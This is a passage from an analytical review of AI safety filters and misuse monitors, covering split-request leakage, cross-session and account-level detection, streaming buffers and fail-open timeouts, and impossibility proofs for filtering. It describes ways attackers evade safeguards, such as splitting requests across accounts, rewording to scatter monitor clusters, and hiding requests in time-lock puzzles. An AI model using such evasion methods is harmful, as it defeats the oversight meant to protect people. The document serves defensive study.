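With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%. Multiplying by $p_{\text{after}}$ gives much more weight to the second rise, which leaves the user nearly certain.

The pupil starts with four equally likely options:

| Replies she has | Options left | Chance of choosing 42 | Leakage in bits |
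|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35, 36, 42, 48 | 25% | 0 |
| Times table only | 35, 42 | 50% | 0.50 |
| No odd answers only | 36, 42, 48 | 33% | 0.14 |
| Both | 42 | 100% | 2.00 |

The two replies leak 0.64 bits when measured separately and 2 bits together. A filter that blocked any reply leaking more than one bit from her starting position would pass both. How much a reply leaks also depends on what the user already knows. For a pupil who has the times-table hint, the second reply raises the chance from 50% to 100% and leaks one bit, but a filter that receives only the afternoon's exchange can't detect that she has the hint.

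Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of every reply below ε, whatever the user already believes, then *k* replies together leak at most *k*ε plus a term for dependence between them. That term is zero if, for example, the model's answers follow deterministically from the facts.

They also describe a simple safeguard that satisfies the condition. It returns the model's real reply with probability ε/*M*, where *M* is the most that any single reply could leak, and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose the school will tolerate half a bit of leakage over ten replies, so ε is 0.05, and the most revealing reply would leak 2 bits. The assistant could then answer only one in forty questions, even from an honest pupil.

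The school could do better by restricting only replies that bear on the exam, but it would still face the trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues show that any safeguard with such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn, and restricts it most when their questions are close to the prohibited one. A pupil revising the seven times table would therefore lose a good deal, compared with little for one revising history.

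The measure suits the school because the school knows the ten answers and can guess what pupils already know, but nobody can do the same calculation for all of weapons chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues tested their approach on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, using an open model's probabilities as the attacker's beliefs. On the biology questions, the most successful attacker using harmless-looking questions gained about twice as much information as the same model using an automated jailbreak, and was flagged less than a third as often by a Llama Guard 3 filter.

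### What it would cost to block harmless answers

The pieces don't have to contain any part of the prohibited answer. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers can improve the open model's performance on harmful tasks.

An operator who wanted to prevent this with an output filter would have to block ordinary science in fields close to the prohibited one. Most people who ask about those fields are students, teachers and working scientists. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers already flagged many hard chemistry questions by mistake, and a filter that prohibited neighbouring topics would be designed to block such questions. If one chemistry question in 100,000 came from someone misusing the answers, the operator would refuse 99,999 honest questions to stop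 it. That person could probably still get much of the same chemistry from a textbook or another company's model.

This seems a poor tradeoff for a whole subject, though it might be acceptable for a narrow topic with few honest users. Most proposed defences therefore judge several answers together instead of further restricting individual ones.

### Monitoring the whole conversation

A monitor can keep a running total of suspicion over a conversation. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a standard method for this, called CUSUM. After turn *i*, the total is

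$$G_i = \max(0,\ G_{i-1} + \ell_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the turn's harm score would be in an attack than in a harmless conversation. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and each turn adds 1.2, the monitor stops the conversation on the third turn. If four turns contribute −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the total ends at 0.4 and nothing happens.

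Split requests seem to resemble the second example. In tests on six open models with four-turn conversations, the monitor flagged only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 15.1%. Flagging 15.1% of conversations at random would have caught slightly more. Pratap and colleagues chose the summing rule themselves because the method they adapted didn't specify one, so the result may not hold for other cumulative monitors. But adding up scores can't help much if every piece looks harmless when scored separately.

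A monitor that judges the messages together does better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language models as monitors of an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. Users in the test split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. The paper measured whether the monitor flagged the conversation at all, and whether its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The table shows results for one monitoring model. Each measure uses the threshold that gave the best result on that measure with at most 10% false positives.

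| Material the monitor judges | Attacks flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message alone | 78% | 33% |
| All messages so far | 96% | 17% |
| Agent's latest action, given all messages so far | 94% | 43% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An operator might not mind, since an early flag still prevents the harm, but it often stops a preparatory step that didn't directly cause harm. Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations with most of the models tested.

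A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking, because a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 100,000 false alarms. The conversations were also synthetic, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on them do not show robustness to a deliberate adversary. Such a monitor would also miss the pupil's two questions about the exam, because she asks them in separate conversations.

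### Reviewing an account

Checking each conversation more strictly can find an attack spread over many conversations, but it also raises many false alarms. In the test data for *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), 109 attack fragments are spread among about 1,100 sessions, roughly 1,000 of which contain no attack material. A monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of those 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms.

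Brown and colleagues instead kept a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave it to a classifier. Compared with judging prompts separately, this raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 for a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model was apparently better at recognising how the prompts fitted together. Attackers could still drive up false positives by mixing in many harmless questions. The method also assumes that the company can trace every question to one user.

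Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a list of the attack components each user has obtained. Experts write down the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model checks the assistant's outputs in each conversation and records the components present as a row of ones and zeros. The detector combines the rows with a logical OR, so a component stays on the list once the user has it, and repeated or irrelevant conversations add nothing. It flags the account when the list covers a preset share of the components for any one kind of attack.

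For question four, the two components could be the times table and the absence of odd answers. The morning's conversation supplies only the first, (1, 0), and the afternoon's supplies only the second, (0, 1), so the account's total is (1, 1).

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. They did not report false-positive rates, so the rates in the last column are calculated by assuming 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, a split that fits their percentages exactly. Magnet's precision is calculated from its reported recall and F1 score.

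| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking beyond one conversation. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the method that keeps 20 messages, a difference that could be due to chance. But when an attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one conversation, Magnet's recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the other method.

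Magnet can't detect an attack unless an expert has listed its components, which limits it in a subject as open-ended as weapons chemistry. Isak and Dressman also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector or spread their work over several accounts.

### Several accounts and identity checks

In a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty targets, attackers used an outside program to divide the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic later identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

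Their own monitor is designed to make such connections during an attack. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, given the conversation so far. The system then converts the conversation to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and uses it to group related conversations from all accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the most suspicious conversations together to determine whether they belong to one attack. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

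Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in ordinary traffic, mostly from coding agents. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, and both wrongly flagged 1.47%.

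At that rate, a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones would produce about 400 wrongful interruptions. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic, so a larger share of interruptions would be wrongful. The harmless conversations in the test were mostly software and web tasks, so the test shows little about how often the system would interrupt legitimate security testers, whose work most resembles an attack.

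Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter related tasks among groups and delay detection. Brown and colleagues revised the system to consider several related groups at once, but acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

An identity check would make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses, but they leave open which of these would withstand an attacker who adapts. At the school, each pupil has one login, so a pupil needs a friend to split the questions between accounts. An organised group already has several people with genuine identities. It can also send part of the work to another company's model, and the first company will have no record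 of that part. Companies could share records of suspicious accounts, but they would then be storing honest users' questions and comparing them across services.

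## How can prohibited text reach the user when the filter has judged correctly?

Prohibited text can still reach the user after a filter correctly flags it. The clearest case comes from the bug bounty on Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, in which participants tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues investigated a report that appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. They found that the classifier had flagged the harmful outputs, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. That is roughly 95 English words, or about a fifth of an average answer in Anthropic's traffic sample.

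Testing the filter on candidate outputs could not have found this error, because such a test never runs the software that should have stopped the stream. The filter's verdict was right, so the test would have recorded a success every time.

Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a universal jailbreak, since it revealed no flaw in the classifier. Leaving it out is reasonable when measuring a classifier, but a company deciding whether its product is safe to release should count it, because the text reached the user. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red-teaming should cover the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers. The infrastructure bugs that Cunningham and colleagues found in later systems suggest that the error was not isolated.

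### How much text gets out before the stream stops

An operator can't recall text that has already reached the user. With a streamed answer, the size of the leak therefore depends on how far the stream has got when the verdict takes effect:

$$L = \max(0,\ c + d - b - h + 1)$$

*L* is the number of harmful tokens the user receives. Harm begins at token *h*, and the filter's score crosses the threshold at token *c*. The model writes *d* more tokens before the stop takes effect, and the system always holds back the latest *b* tokens in a buffer. When the stream stops, the model has written *c* + *d* tokens and the user has received all but the last *b*.

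The delay *d*, measured in tokens, is the time the filter takes to reach a verdict multiplied by the model's speed. Microsoft estimates that its filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check text. In 100 milliseconds, a model that writes 50 tokens per second produces 5 tokens, and one that writes 200 tokens per second produces 20. Anthropic's error had the same effect as a *d* of up to 128 tokens.

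Suppose the harm begins at token 200, the score crosses the threshold at token 230 and *d* is 5. Without a buffer, the user receives 36 harmful tokens. The table also gives the number of harmful tokens leaked by a filter that doesn't detect the harm until token 300.

| Tokens held back | Leak if flagged at token 230 | Leak if flagged at token 300 | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 106 | none |
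| 20 | 16 | 86 | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | 0 | 66 | 0.8 seconds |
| 128 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 seconds |

The extra wait is *b* divided by the model's speed. The user notices it only at the start, because after that the text appears at its normal pace. Holding back a whole answer of 607 tokens would make the user wait about 12 seconds.

In this example, most of the leak comes from the gap between *h* and *c*. Some gap is unavoidable, since the first few words of a harmful passage are often harmless alone. Smoothing a probe's scores, as Cunningham and colleagues do, widens the gap. If every token scores −4 before the harm begins and 3 afterwards, a 16-token average doesn't cross a threshold of 0 until the tenth harmful token. Their exchange classifier also evaluates tokens in batches, so it can't raise a flag until a batch is complete.

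*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks each token before release. This corresponds to a buffer of *d* + 1 tokens in the formula, which removes the effect of the verdict's delay. The user would still receive *c* − *h* harmful tokens, or 30 in the example.

A guard also has to keep up with the model. The one built by Lenin and colleagues scores one token while the model generates the next, so it adds delay only if its step takes longer than the model's. When the guard scored 64 answers at once on a single H100 AI processor, each step took 23.7 milliseconds, or about 42 tokens per second for each answer. If the model wrote 60 tokens per second and the system didn't wait for the guard, the guard would be about 180 tokens behind by the end of a 607-token answer.

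### How quickly streaming guards react

Developers of streaming guards report their delays in ways that are hard to compare. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* states that in nearly 86% of cases, the first token the streaming version flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as harmful. A buffer of one sentence would therefore stop most of the leaks in that setting. In a harder setting, the guard detected harmful content within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time, and in the remaining cases it detected the content later or not at all.

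In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report that their Streaming Content Monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) above 0.95 after processing an average of 18% of an answer's tokens. This average doesn't show how much harmful text a user would receive. In a 607-token answer, 18% is about 109 tokens. Without a buffer, the user would receive about 109 harmful tokens if the answer was harmful from its first word, but none if the harm began at token 200.

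In test data, unsafe responses may more often turn harmful near the start than later. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) criticises earlier data in which most unsafe responses follow this pattern. On such data, a guard can appear to detect harm quickly just because it flags text readily at the start. The report's own benchmark therefore includes responses with a long harmless opening, and only some of these turn harmful.

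*NExT-Guard* provides some evidence that guards do stop too early. Human annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses, and the researchers compared its position with the point where each guard intervened. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the monitor by Li and colleagues tended to intervene before that token, while the researchers' own guard intervened close to it. The researchers had chosen responses whose harmful parts were easy to locate, so the difference might not hold for responses with subtler harm.

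Stopping early prevents a leak, but the guard may be blocking on weak evidence. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors of AI agents, gives an extreme example. A detector made of 847 text-matching rules raised its alarm on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because its rules also matched harmless code. Ordinary accuracy scores would count such an alarm as a detection.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) classifies a guard's intervention on each of 813 unsafe responses as on time, late or missed. An intervention is on time if it comes by the end of the first harmful sentence, because the annotations don't locate the harm more precisely. A guard that stopped every answer at its first word would always be on time, so the measure is only useful alongside a false-positive rate on harmless answers, which the paper tests separately.

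According to *FreoStream* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that a streaming guard has to judge each token without seeing the ones that follow. This leads it both to block sensitive but harmless answers and to miss jailbreaks. A buffer helps here too, because it lets the filter consider the next few tokens before the system sends the current one.

### Filters that run after delivery

Some cloud providers let customers stream text without a buffer. By default, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which gives companies access to OpenAI's models, collects text in chunks and checks each chunk before sending it. The alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, sends text immediately and checks it afterwards. In *Content filtering*, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the prohibited content. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, roughly twice what Anthropic's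 error let out, though Microsoft's service allows this by design.

In a recorded example in Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song. The service sends the words one by one, then sends a verdict on nearly 1,000 characters it has already sent, and only then stops the stream.

When Microsoft (2023) introduced the asynchronous mode, it required customers to apply for approval because some harmful passages might get through. It has since opened the mode to all customers. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal tools and writing assistants. It describes the brief appearance of prohibited text as "expected behavior" and advises developers to make their applications remove the text from the screen.

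Removing text after it has been sent may not achieve much. A pupil who has seen "42" for half a second knows the answer to question four, and someone who connects to the service with her own program can keep everything the program receives.

Developers may also choose the faster mode without much thought about safety. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the programming toolkit AI SDK, lists switching to the Asynchronous Filter among the fixes users have reported for slow, uneven streaming.

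Amazon offers the same choice on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode scans every chunk before sending it, while asynchronous mode may send inappropriate content before the scan is complete. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, and a larger interval means larger chunks.

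These documents establish that the route exists, but they are not reports of attacks that used it.

### Channels the filter doesn't cover

Suppose the pupil asks the assistant to prepare a revision sheet. The assistant writes the ten exam answers into a shared file and replies, "I've saved your sheet." The filter checks the reply and rightly passes it, but nothing checks the file.

An AI agent writes to a file by making a tool call, a structured message to another program. Microsoft's system can scan tool calls and the tools' responses as well as the user's input and the final output, but only if the operator has configured those checks. Microsoft lists harmful content passing through tool calls as a known symptom of leaving those checks out. Its system also doesn't cover audio models. agentgateway is a program that routes traffic to models. By default, its request filter covers ordinary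 messages but not tool calls, though the operator can extend its scope. None of this documentation identifies a specific leak through a file or tool call, so the revision sheet example remains hypothetical.

In one public case, a filter attached to a model did not cover an agent that used the model. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported on Microsoft's support forum that he had tried to trigger every filter category through the agent, which replied as if the filter did not exist. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff answered that the filter worked in direct tests of the model but not when an agent called it, and that other users had reported similar behavior. The moderator had not established the cause.

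In another case, the filter didn't cover streamed responses. Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026) records a design decision for software that connects language models to TYPO3, a system for managing websites. The software screened complete responses before passing them on, but streamed responses could not go through the same sequence of checks, which left what Netresearch called an "unscreened, unaudited blind spot". Its fix examines the text after the stream ends and records any violation, so it can reveal a leak but not prevent it. It examines only the first 50,000 bytes, on the reasoning that a model repeating a secret usually does so early.

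Filter settings can also differ between products built on the same model. In Microsoft's system, an agent's settings completely replace those of the model it uses, so the agent may have weaker filters than the operator set for the model. The setting labels also make misconfiguration easier. Microsoft describes "Low" as flagging everything from low severity upwards and also as the least restrictive setting, although a filter that flags more is more restrictive. An operator who chose "High" for maximum protection could end up blocking only the most severe content.

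Microsoft lets approved customers turn off its filters for some categories of content. There are legitimate reasons to do so, but anyone who gained access to such a customer's account would receive unfiltered output in those categories. This risk is inferred from the arrangement, not drawn from a reported incident.

### Timeouts and retries

An operator has to decide whether the system will send the text anyway (fail open) or block it (fail closed) when the filter doesn't return a verdict in time. Azure's filter fails open. Microsoft states in its *Content filtering overview* that if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, so the application can detect the problem only by checking the filter's results for an error message.

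A filter that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the system fails open, every answer during that time goes out unchecked. A user on Microsoft's community forum complained of getting the filter's error result every time. This may be a public case of the filter not running, but the post doesn't show that prohibited text reached anyone.

Retries can make a small leak larger. If the user sees 36 harmful tokens before each attempt is blocked, and the application automatically retries with a differently worded answer, five attempts may reveal up to 180 tokens, or fewer if the answers overlap. An application might also respond to an error by sending the request to a backup model that has no filter.

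Another Netresearch finding suggests how unintended retries could start. In its test environment, a block by the filter came back as a server error, as if the program had crashed. Software commonly repeats requests after server errors, so it could resubmit a blocked request automatically. This retry route is inferred from how such software works, and no reported leak supports it.

### Remedies and how to check them

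The most direct remedy is to release text only after the filter has cleared it. *SentGuard* (2026) does this one sentence at a time, checking finished sentences while the model writes the next ones. This gives the filter more context than a single token would, and the user doesn't have to wait for the complete answer.

A tester can check a buffer by setting the filter to block a harmless marker phrase, having the model write the phrase at known positions with more text after it, and recording what reaches the user. Anything that arrives after the flag is a leak. This test would probably have exposed Anthropic's error quickly. But it checks only the delivery software, because a filter recognises a fixed phrase immediately. To choose the buffer's size, the operator also needs to know how late the filter recognises real prohibited content, and should plan for the slow cases instead of the average.

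A filter that looks for exact strings can also miss one that is split between two chunks. If one chunk ends with "forty-" and the next begins with "two", the school's word list may match neither. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) solves this for canaries, marker strings planted in a private document collection to reveal when a chatbot is leaking it. The system checks each chunk together with the previous one, and releases the previous one only if the pair is clean. Each chunk must be at least as long as the longest canary. The method delays the output by one chunk, and a tester can check that it works by placing markers across chunk boundaries.

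The remedy for timeouts is to fail closed. API7, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, documents a setting that blocks a request if Amazon's filter fails or takes longer than a set limit, two seconds in its example. The operator can check the setting by disconnecting the filter in a test environment and confirming that no answers arrive. Failing closed makes the chatbot unavailable whenever the filter is down, which seems acceptable for a system that could help with weapons but perhaps not for one that only filters swearing.

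To find channels the filter does not cover, a tester needs a list of every way text can leave the system, including streamed and complete answers, files, tool calls, agents and each type of account. The tester sends the same marker through all of them and repeats the test whenever the configuration changes. Klymok did much the same by hand when he tried every filter category through his agent.

An operator can also monitor delivery in normal use by recording, for each answer, how much text the filter has cleared and how much the user has received. The amount received should never exceed the amount cleared. Microsoft's asynchronous mode reports how far it has checked the text, so an application can hold back everything beyond that point. The application has to hold the text back on the operator's server, because users can read anything that reaches their browser, even if the page doesn't display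 it.

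## Is there proof that some bypass always exists?

An operator can use a harmless marker phrase to find a delivery fault and then fix it. Wrong verdicts by the filter are harder to rule out, and several papers since 2025 claim to prove that nobody can rule them out completely. The press has reported these proofs in sweeping terms, under headlines such as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

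The cryptographers proved only that there could be an assistant that no quick filter can guard, and the school may own a different one. They did not prove that for every filter the school could install, there is a request that gets past it.

### Puzzles that take too long to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with fewer resources than the model they guard. Its proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set number of steps that must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help.

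In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this on the result, for *t* rounds in all. With *n* = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten rounds give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so she can take a shortcut. She divides 2^10 by 6 × 10, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. When the two primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a shortcut for a solver who doesn't have them. Decades of experience support the assumption that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

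The proof imagines an attacker who locks a prohibited request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as the random variation in wording that ordinary prompts contain. The model has time to solve the puzzle and answer the request. A filter without that much time can't read the request, and can't even tell the disguised prompts from ordinary ones. In symbols,

$$\forall G\ \ \exists (M', G')\ \ \forall F:\quad \big|P(F \text{ blocks a prompt from } G') - P(F \text{ blocks a prompt from } G)\big| \le \delta$$

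Here *G* produces ordinary prompts, *G′* produces disguised ones, *M′* is the model, *F* is any filter that runs much faster than *M′*, and δ is a small number. The limit has the same form as the earlier one for fruit lists, except that those lists were identical and these prompts differ in ways that a fast program can't detect. A filter that blocks 0.1% of ordinary prompts will therefore block about 0.1% of the disguised ones.

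The theorem requires ordinary prompts to be varied enough to hide a puzzle. If pupils could only choose from twenty preset questions, a filter could check each prompt against the list. The formal statement also requires the filter's running time to grow more slowly than *t*^ε, for some unspecified ε below 1. A filter that uses a fixed share of the model's computing, whether 1% or 25%, doesn't meet this requirement because its running time grows in proportion to *t*. It might still fail on a puzzle that needs all *t* steps, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

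The model *M′* is also unusual, because Ball and colleagues design it to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey the contents, while behaving almost exactly like a normal model on ordinary prompts. They acknowledge that such a model may seem contrived. It should still worry a regulator or customer who has to filter a model without being able to inspect it, since tests with ordinary prompts would almost never reveal the extra behaviour. A developer that guards its own model can also read the model's activations with a probe. The theorem doesn't cover such a filter, but that doesn't prove the probe would work.

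In the revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues defend the assumed resource gap by pointing out that most guard models are far smaller than the models they protect. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports attacks that exploited such a gap against deployed input filters.

### Output filters, and filters that rewrite

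A disguised prompt that gets past the input filter still leads to an answer in plain words, which the output filter can catch. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters: for every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

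But they concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem only matters for content whose harm is difficult to judge. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded. Exam answers in plain words are easy to recognise, and detailed weapons instructions usually are too.

In the proof, the harm is also hidden from the user. Harm is measured by what eventually happens in the world, and computing it may require far more computation than the model or the filter can manage. A pupil who received such an output couldn't extract the answer to question four. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but the proof would then cover only faster filters. In that case, she might leave her laptop to solve the puzzle overnight. But somebody would first have to build an assistant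 that hides answers in this way. The theorem doesn't show that a user can prompt an ordinary model to do it.

Some filters alter a text instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues introduce their work on these filters by saying it covers changes to prompts or outputs, but their theorem covers only prompts. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a text that someone with a secret key can detect. Suppose a watermark survives a certain class of edits, such as swapping words for synonyms. Then there is a model that misbehaves when a prompt contains the watermark, and a filter limited to those edits can't remove the watermark without also rejecting ordinary prompts.

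The attacker and the model must share the key, so the result applies only to a model that already cooperates with the attacker. A filter that summarised every prompt in new words might well destroy the pattern, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks resistant to all edits are beyond the state of the art. Their results do not cover a filter that deletes the dangerous lines from an answer.

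### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the stronger claim that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it as a mathematical proof. It extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

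Vassilev models guardrails as a checker that accepts only statements with a valid proof. For each of the infinitely many prompts *x* that a policy blocks, he considers the statement that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

Now suppose the checker could prove it for at least one of them. A short program could go through all possible proofs until it found one of this statement that the checker accepts, then output the prompt the proof is about. If the fixed part of this program takes 1,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program needs only about 1,020 bits, since writing down *n* takes 20. But it would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. So for large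 *n*, the checker can never prove the statement for any prompt.

This argument is a known form of Gödel's theorem, and it correctly shows that a certain statement is unprovable. But that statement is about the length of programs that output the prompt, not about whether the prompt is prohibited, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow.

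The claim can't be right as stated, either. If the school blocked every request, its guardrails would be a finite set of one rule, and no prompt could defeat them. A correct theorem would have to require that the system remain useful, and Vassilev's doesn't.

Vassilev's checker is also a poor model of a trained classifier, which can block a text without proof that it is prohibited and can still be useful if it blocks some texts wrongly. He offers a second theorem for prompts of limited length, but one of the two cases in its proof is trivial. In that case, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, so the checker correctly does not accept it.

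His practical advice is better than the proof, and the long record of successful jailbreaks is enough to justify it. He recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates and preparation for quick recovery, so that, as he told NIST, "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

### When an exact filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use the same branch of logic more carefully. They call a filter exact if it blocks every prohibited output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can output any finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some program can always determine in finite time whether a text violates it.

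A filter can exactly enforce a ban on certain words, but not a ban on code that would ever delete a file when run. A program that could enforce the second ban exactly could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Policies that no program can enforce exactly are called undecidable. Any filter that blocks every output prohibited by an undecidable policy also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If it blocked only finitely many, its developer could list them as exceptions and the filter would be exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

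Trained classifiers are programs, so the theorem applies to them. But it may matter little in practice, since the infinitely many mistakes may all be on texts that nobody would ask for. Amer and colleagues stress that their results set no minimum for the average error rate.

The theorem also doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length, because a finite table could then hold the correct verdict on each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table for answers of exactly 607 tokens would have 10^3035 entries. That is far too many to build, so proving that a perfect filter exists doesn't help the school make one, just as proving that a bypass exists doesn't help the pupil find it.

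Amer and colleagues find that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a list of named actions by an AI agent if it sees every action and can stop each one. They therefore favour controlling what an agent does over judging the text that requests it.

### A floor for filters with limited queries

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that filters can't reduce harm below a certain level. They start from the observation that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. They state that for every *q*, there is a constant $c_q$ above zero such that every filter limited to *q* model queries per prompt lets harmful outputs through at a rate of at least $c_q$.

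A filter that always returns a refusal has a harmful rate of zero, so the claim needs a further condition. It does hold if the filter has to return one of the model's own answers. Suppose each answer to a prompt has an independent chance *p* of being harmful. Even a filter with perfect judgement must return something harmful when all *q* answers are harmful, which happens with probability

$$c_q = p^q$$

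If *p* is 10% and the filter can choose from four answers, this is one in 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as *q* grows. A real output filter can block the answer, so even this lower bound doesn't apply to it. Another of their bounds, for filters that only receive statistical summaries, is proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures the complexity of the harmful content and *m* is the number of queries, so it also approaches zero as *m* grows.

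Dutt and colleagues report that harmful rates levelled off above zero in their experiments. With the simplest filter, the rate for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. Four query budgets are too few to tell whether this is a floor or a slow decline. The three main filters chose between answers largely by keyword scores, and the experiments also used a keyword rule to grade the results. Dutt and colleagues list the lack of human grading as a limitation. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about trained classifiers.

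### Existence and cost

Even a valid proof that every filter has a bypass would not show how long an attacker needs to find one. Suppose exactly one ten-token prompt defeated the school's filter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 candidates, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 10^36 years. Real attackers don't search blindly, so a defender can't rely on this figure, but it shows why the effort an attack takes has to be measured.

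Ball and colleagues do consider how much work a bypass takes, since their attacker can produce disguised prompts quickly. But those prompts are guaranteed to work only on the model designed for the proof. That model also answers a hidden request as well as an open one, so there is no jailbreak tax. Real models answer hidden requests less well, as the Claude models' losses under complex ciphers showed. Amer and colleagues count wrong verdicts without considering whether the text would help anyone, and they leave out cases where a user combines permitted answers.

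An operator can avoid all these limits by blocking everything suspicious, if it can tolerate blocking some harmless prompts too. That isn't workable in the setting Ball and colleagues study, because the disguised prompts are indistinguishable from ordinary ones and the filter would have to block both. Most actual disguises are easier to notice, and blocking them does little harm where honest users rarely send anything similar.

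Amer and colleagues add that excessive blocking can be dangerous, since the blocked text may include a warning or a remedy. When a prohibition depends on a text's meaning or effect, they advise setting a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified attacker, rather than requiring that a system never produce the content.

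## How have deployed filters held up against determined attackers?

The school could measure how much effort it takes to bypass its filter by offering a prize to any pupil who extracts all ten answers. Developers and governments test real filters in much the same way and have published many results since 2025. Nearly all of these tests cover the guarded model together with its filters, so a successful attack seldom shows which part failed.

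### Anthropic's first bounty

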